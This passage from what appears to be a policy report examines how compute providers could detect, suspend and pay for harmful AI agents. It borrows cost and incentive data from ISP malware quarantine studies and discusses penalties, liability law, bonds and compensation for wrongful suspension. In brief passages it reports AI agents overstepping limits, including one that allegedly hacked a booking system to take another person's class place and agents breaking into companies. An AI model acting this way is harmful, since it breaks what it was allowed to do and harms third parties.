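| Interrupted work | Harmless programs stopped for each harmful one |
| Appeals | Number, share successful and time to a decision |

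Each figure can be misleading by itself. A provider can shorten its time to action by suspending customers carelessly, or report few wrongful suspensions because its appeal form is hard to find. Publishing both figures together makes these problems easier to notice.

Counting successful appeals will also miss wrongly suspended customers who gave up and left. An outside auditor should therefore examine a random sample of suspensions. By a standard rule, if the sample contains no mistakes, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3 divided by the sample size. If the auditor checks 300 suspensions and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%. With a sample of only 30, the rate could still be nearly 10%.

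Recurrence is the hardest figure to interpret, because an agent that has moved to another provider looks the same to the original provider as one its operator has repaired. An exchange like the one Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose could count some of these moves by matching identifiers across companies. Until one exists, providers should label the figure as recurrence on their own servers.

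## Who pays for detection, suspension and mistakes

Every step of a suspension procedure costs money, and most of the people it protects are not the provider's customers. ISPs faced the same problem, and the most detailed cost figures come from them.

### What an infected customer costs an ISP

Infection data has usually cost ISPs little. Australia's regulator sent its reports for free, and *Routinized Desktop Intervention and Remediation* (Lorenzen, 2013) notes that Japanese ISPs paid nothing to join the Cyber Clean Center. To match an address to a customer, ISPs mainly use records they already keep.

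The cost of a walled garden is less clear. Van Eeten and Bauer (2008) interviewed 57 professionals at ISPs, banks, software companies and other organisations for *Economics of Malware*. One ISP's security officer told them that its walled garden had taken "a server or two" and his own time. Çetin and colleagues, by contrast, say that setting one up and maintaining it is a significant investment. The officer could reuse equipment his company already had, which not every ISP can do.

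The ISPs in these interviews named customer contact as their main security cost. A medium-sized ISP estimated that an incoming call cost €8 and an outgoing call €16, with similar costs for email, and others confirmed that range. However, an expert on internet traffic thought security staff might be overlooking the cost of extra network capacity, which comes out of another department's budget.

American figures for the cost of a call are higher. *Might Governments Clean-up Malware?*, a 2010 paper by Clayton at the University of Cambridge, cites $20–40 for a typical help-desk call and $50 for a support call at an ISP. Clayton compared these figures with an ISP's yearly profit of about $60–67 per customer to test the common claim that one call uses up a year's profit. The claim is exaggerated, but a $50 call would use up most of that profit.

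### Supporting 1,000 quarantined customers

The 2018 study by Çetin and colleagues makes a rough estimate possible. Of the 1,208 customers quarantined over six months, 468 contacted the help desk, 966 times in all, by telephone, in shops or by online chat. The abuse desk also received 2,027 emails from 600 customers. At €8 for each contact, 1,000 such customers would cost:

| Contact | Number per 1,000 customers | Cost |
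|---|---:|---:|
| Help desk | 800 | €6,400 |
| Emails to the abuse desk | 1,678 | €13,400 |
| Total | 2,478 | €19,800 |

That is about €20 per customer, including repeat quarantines. Phoning every customer once would add €16,000. The estimate combines prices from 2007 with contact rates from 2017, possibly at a different ISP, and a quick email may cost less than a call.

Lost customers would cost less than support, at least at first. About 32 in 1,000 threatened to cancel. If all of them had left, the ISP would have lost about $2,000 in profit in the first year, plus later profits and the cost of finding new customers.

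An ISP with four million customers and 40,000 infections would pay about €800,000 to put every infected customer through quarantine, or 20 cents per subscriber. If another 40,000 customers became infected every month, the yearly cost would be €2.40 per subscriber, roughly 5% of the profit Clayton estimated. An officer at a large ISP told Van Eeten and Bauer that tens of thousands of customers would qualify for quarantine at any time, and that the business side would clearly not accept the cost. On these figures the cost is substantial, but the industry could probably bear it if every ISP had to pay it.

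Germany's advice centre was cheaper per machine. According to Lorenzen, it spent about €1.2 million in its first year, or less than €6 for each computer cleaned. About 99% of users managed without the telephone hotline. But the spending figure seems to leave out what ISPs spent on notices and what antivirus companies spent on the cleaning tools.

### Why ISPs hold back, and why some acted anyway

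Çetin and colleagues describe a possible prisoner's dilemma among ISPs. If every ISP quarantined infected machines, an annoyed customer would gain little by switching providers. But an ISP that acts alone bears the costs and complaints while its rivals share the benefits, so each would prefer the others to act.

Some ISPs' behavior fits this argument. Van Eeten and Bauer found that ISPs did little to advertise that they isolated infected machines, for fear of putting off new customers. At one company, staff needed years to get permission to block port 25, a common route for spam. The block cost nothing, but the business units feared its effect on their clients.

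Yet every ISP in the interviews described substantial efforts against malware, though no regulation required them to make any. Blacklisting was a major reason. At one medium-sized ISP, fraudsters opened more than a thousand email accounts and sent so much spam that other networks blacklisted its mail servers. About 30,000 customers called to complain. At €8 a call, those calls would cost €240,000, as much as supporting 12,000 quarantined customers in the example above. The ISP then spent millions on monitoring equipment and finally blocked port 25.

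ISPs that responded to reports also gained goodwill. Security staff at other companies helped them faster and gave them more time to fix problems before blacklisting them. Lorenzen mentions reports that American ISPs lost fewer customers after introducing clean-up programmes. These programmes often included free antivirus software, which may have been what customers valued.

These benefits justified only limited clean-up. A security expert told Van Eeten and Bauer that blacklisting a single customer's address had "exactly zero impact on the ISP". ISPs typically isolated tens of machines a day, or perhaps hundreds at the largest companies, which was enough to limit their own trouble with blacklists. The ISPs that agreed to interviews were probably better than average. Clayton adds that large ISPs face less pressure, because a small network that blocks a large one mostly hurts itself.

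Compute providers probably have similar incentives, but with larger gaps. A host may be put on a blocklist if a customer's agent sends spam, but it may never be listed if the agent quietly breaks into one company. A business that rents many servers is also worth far more to its provider than a household is to an ISP, so the provider loses more by suspending it.

### Public money for clean-up

Governments can pay to start a service that companies would not build alone, as Germany did with its advice centre. Kraft argued that a shared centre would save every ISP money because customers needed the same support whichever ISP they used. He was recruiting ISPs to the scheme and gave no figures, but the reasoning is sound for costs that every company would otherwise duplicate. However, the subsidy gave ISPs little reason to look for more infections.

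For compute providers, a start-up subsidy would make the most sense for services that small hosts cannot afford alone, such as checking urgent reports at night. Large cloud companies can pay for these services themselves.

Clayton went further and proposed that governments subsidise each clean-up. The ISP would tell the customer about the infection, and a customer who could not remove it would pay about $30 for a technician. The government would choose the contractors by tender and pay the rest of the cost. Customers would be charged because they might take fewer precautions if repairs were free.

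Contractors could bid less than the repair cost because they could sell these customers other products. Clayton's formula for the lowest bid, T, is:

T = (1 − n) × (C − e − v × V) − n × N − f × F

- C is the cost of a clean-up ($70) and e is the customer's payment ($30).
- n is the share of customers who buy a new computer instead (5%), and N is the profit on each one ($100).
- v is the share who buy antivirus software (50%), and V is the profit on each sale ($42).
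- f × F is the expected profit from later business ($4).

With these values, T = 0.95 × (70 − 30 − 21) − 5 − 4 = $9.05. Clayton gives $11.05, apparently because he did not multiply the repair cost by 0.95. If 1% of computers needed cleaning each month and half of those used the service, the government would pay about 54 cents per computer a year, or 66 cents using Clayton's figure.

The result depends heavily on the contractor's antivirus sales, which might be very low now that Windows includes antivirus software. Without those sales, the bid rises to $29 and the yearly cost to a still modest $1.74 per computer.

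Clayton expected ISPs to worry that contractors would poach their customers, and suggested restricting contractors' marketing to those customers. He also accepted that governments are often bad at buying computer services, but argued that here they would only have to choose the cheapest bidder of adequate quality.

His case is weaker for AI agents, because paying for an operator's repairs would often make taxpayers cover a business cost. A subsidy would be easier to defend for a charity or small business whose server had been hacked.

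### Penalties for responding slowly

Clayton had published a tougher proposal with Anderson and two others in 2008. An ISP would pay a fixed penalty if an infected machine was still misbehaving some time after a report, for example three hours. The proposal rejected ordinary liability because lawsuits would be expensive and the harm from one infected machine is hard to value, although Van Eeten and colleagues describe it as making ISPs liable for infected machines.

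Anderson and his co-authors compared this with the fixed sums that airlines in the EU owe passengers for cancelled flights. They suggested paying the penalty to the first person to report the machine, or perhaps the first ten. Because ISPs might cut off innocent customers to avoid penalties, they also proposed giving customers the right to reconnect if they accepted liability for any further harm.

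A short deadline would suit fast-moving AI agents. But it should apply only to well-documented reports, and a provider should be able to meet it with a mild restriction, such as blocking traffic to the victim. Paying reporters is riskier because it would encourage floods of automated reports, and a dishonest reporter could hack a server and then report it. The money could go to the victim or a public fund instead.

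The size of the penalty matters less than how it compares with the cost of a wrongful suspension. Let P be the penalty for ignoring a correct report, K the compensation for acting on a wrong one, and p the probability that the report is correct. Ignoring the report costs the provider p × P on average, and acting on it costs (1 − p) × K. A provider that considers only these two costs will act when p is greater than K ÷ (P + K). With a penalty of €1,000:

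| Compensation for a wrongful suspension | The provider acts if the report's chance of being correct is above |
|---:|---:|
| €0 | 0% |
| €250 | 20% |
| €1,000 | 50% |
| €4,000 | 80% |

If a provider pays nothing for wrongful suspensions, it will suspend customers on almost any report. Lawmakers should therefore set the amount it pays for a wrongful suspension together with the amount it pays for failing to suspend, each in proportion to the harm that the mistake does. The amounts should also vary with the severity of the restriction.

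### Charging the customer

The remaining option, charging the person whose machine caused the trouble, worked poorly for home users. One ISP told Van Eeten and Bauer that no more than 10% of its customers would buy a virus filter for email, so it included the filter in everyone's subscription and expected to save money overall. Only about 7% of the quarantined customers in the 2018 study asked for a paid technician. In the United States, Comcast's partner McAfee charged $89.95 for a skilled technician's help, more than many people would want to spend on a problem that mostly affects others.

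It is fairer to charge the operators of agents, who can include the cost in their own prices. A provider could charge the operator for investigating a confirmed incident, but it should waive the charge if the operator reported the problem promptly. Otherwise operators would have a reason not to report problems. Customers should never be charged for the investigation of a false positive, and the general cost of an abuse desk should be included in the price all customers pay.

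### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

A common approach in the economics of law is to place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. With AI agents, who that is depends on how the agent runs and what each company knows at the time. The entries below are inferences.

| Stage | Agent calls a hosted model | Agent runs an open model on rented chips |
|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | The developer, through the model's safeguards; the operator, by limiting the agent's permissions | The operator |
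| While it runs, before anyone complains | The operator, or the developer if it monitors the calls | The operator |
| After a well-documented report | Whichever of the developer, operator and compute provider receives the report | The operator, if honest and easy to reach; otherwise the compute provider |

Until a compute provider receives a good report about a harmful agent, it is rarely the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, because it would have to inspect many innocent customers to find that agent. Once it has the report, it may only need to check the evidence and block a connection. It should therefore pay for ignoring good reports, but not for every harm that a customer's agent causes.

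The developer of an open model is a harder case, since it could have built better safeguards but cannot control the copies that others run.

### The law of liability in late 2026

Courts have not settled how to divide responsibility for an agent's actions. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a fully booked fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and took another person's place. A victim in such a case might blame the user, the company that deployed the agent, the model's developer or the cloud provider.

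California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It does not make them automatically liable, because they can still argue that their conduct did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen the harm, or that others share the blame. It is unclear whether the law covers a company that only rents out servers, since such a company has not obviously developed, modified or used the customer's AI.

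The main dispute is between strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm its agent causes, no matter how careful the company was. Under negligence, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions.

Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove what went wrong inside a company whose records they cannot see. It also gives companies a reason to consider whether to run a risky agent at all. But it could discourage companies from running useful agents whose remaining risks nobody knows how to remove. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law, at least if the courts consider AI socially useful.

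Negligence is harder to prove while standards of reasonable care are still developing. Anat Lior, another law professor, replied that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. Records of ignored warnings would also help a victim. In the Hugging Face case, a plaintiff could point out that OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert in June.

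Lior thinks leading AI developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy models should share it when their choices contribute to the harm. This fits hosted models well, but for open models on rented chips, the operator usually has more control than the developer.

Negligence is a better rule for compute providers than strict liability, which would push them to inspect customers' private data or turn away small customers whose risks they could not judge. Under negligence, a court could ask whether the provider had received a credible report and how quickly it responded.

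From December 2026, an EU directive on product liability will also make it easier to claim for harm caused by defective commercial AI software. It covers only claims by individuals, so a company whose systems an agent broke into would need another legal basis.

### Should operators post a bond or insure?

Liability does little good if the operator cannot pay. A bond (money set aside in advance) or compulsory insurance would guarantee some payment, though the two suit different risks.

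Suppose an operator's agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing €5 million of damage, an expected loss of €500 a year. A bond covering the full damage would tie up €5 million, costing the operator €250,000 a year at 5% interest. An insurer could spread the risk across many operators and charge a premium much closer to €500, plus its own costs. Insurance is therefore better for rare disasters, while a small bond could cover frequent costs such as investigations.

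Insurers would have trouble setting premiums because there are few past incidents. A flaw in one popular model could also lead to claims from thousands of operators at once. Malicious operators would probably avoid both requirements by using stolen identities or hacked servers.

Requiring all operators to carry insurance would burden students and small companies whose agents can do little damage. A more reasonable rule would require it only from operators that run agents on a large scale or give them access to critical systems. A provider could ask for a bond after repeated incidents. Anderson's right to reconnect would also work better with a bond, because an operator that promised to pay for further harm would have to show that it could. Even then, a provider should not reconnect an agent during a confirmed attack.

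### Paying for a wrongful suspension

The provider should normally compensate a customer it has wrongly suspended, because the provider chose how carefully to check the evidence. Refunding the rent for the lost hours would often be far too little, because a suspended business may lose much more than the price of its server. But if providers had to cover every loss, including those of their customers' customers, they might be afraid to suspend anyone.

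A reasonable compromise would depend on how the mistake happened:

- If the provider followed a sound procedure, it pays a fixed amount for each hour of the suspension, up to a limit.
- If it skipped the checks or ignored an appeal, it pays the customer's full proven losses.
- If someone knowingly sent a false report, the provider compensates the customer and recovers the money from that person.
- If a government ordered the suspension, the government pays.

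With fixed payments, customers would not have to sue over small losses. Businesses that would lose more than the limit could buy interruption insurance or keep a backup with another provider.

A good-faith shield would protect providers from lawsuits over honest mistakes. One argument for it is that company lawyers are cautious. Van Eeten and Bauer found that some European ISPs did not let security staff use evidence of malicious activity from their own networks because their lawyers feared breaking privacy law, though some legal experts thought the fear was groundless. A clear rule could change such decisions even if courts would rarely have punished the provider.

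Complete immunity would go too far, because a provider that pays nothing for wrongful suspensions has little reason to check reports. MAAWG made a similar point about ISPs when it asked only for limited immunity. Immunity should therefore apply only if the provider checked the evidence, chose a proportionate restriction, told the customer and answered the appeal on time. It should protect the provider from claims for the customer's full losses, but not from the fixed payment.
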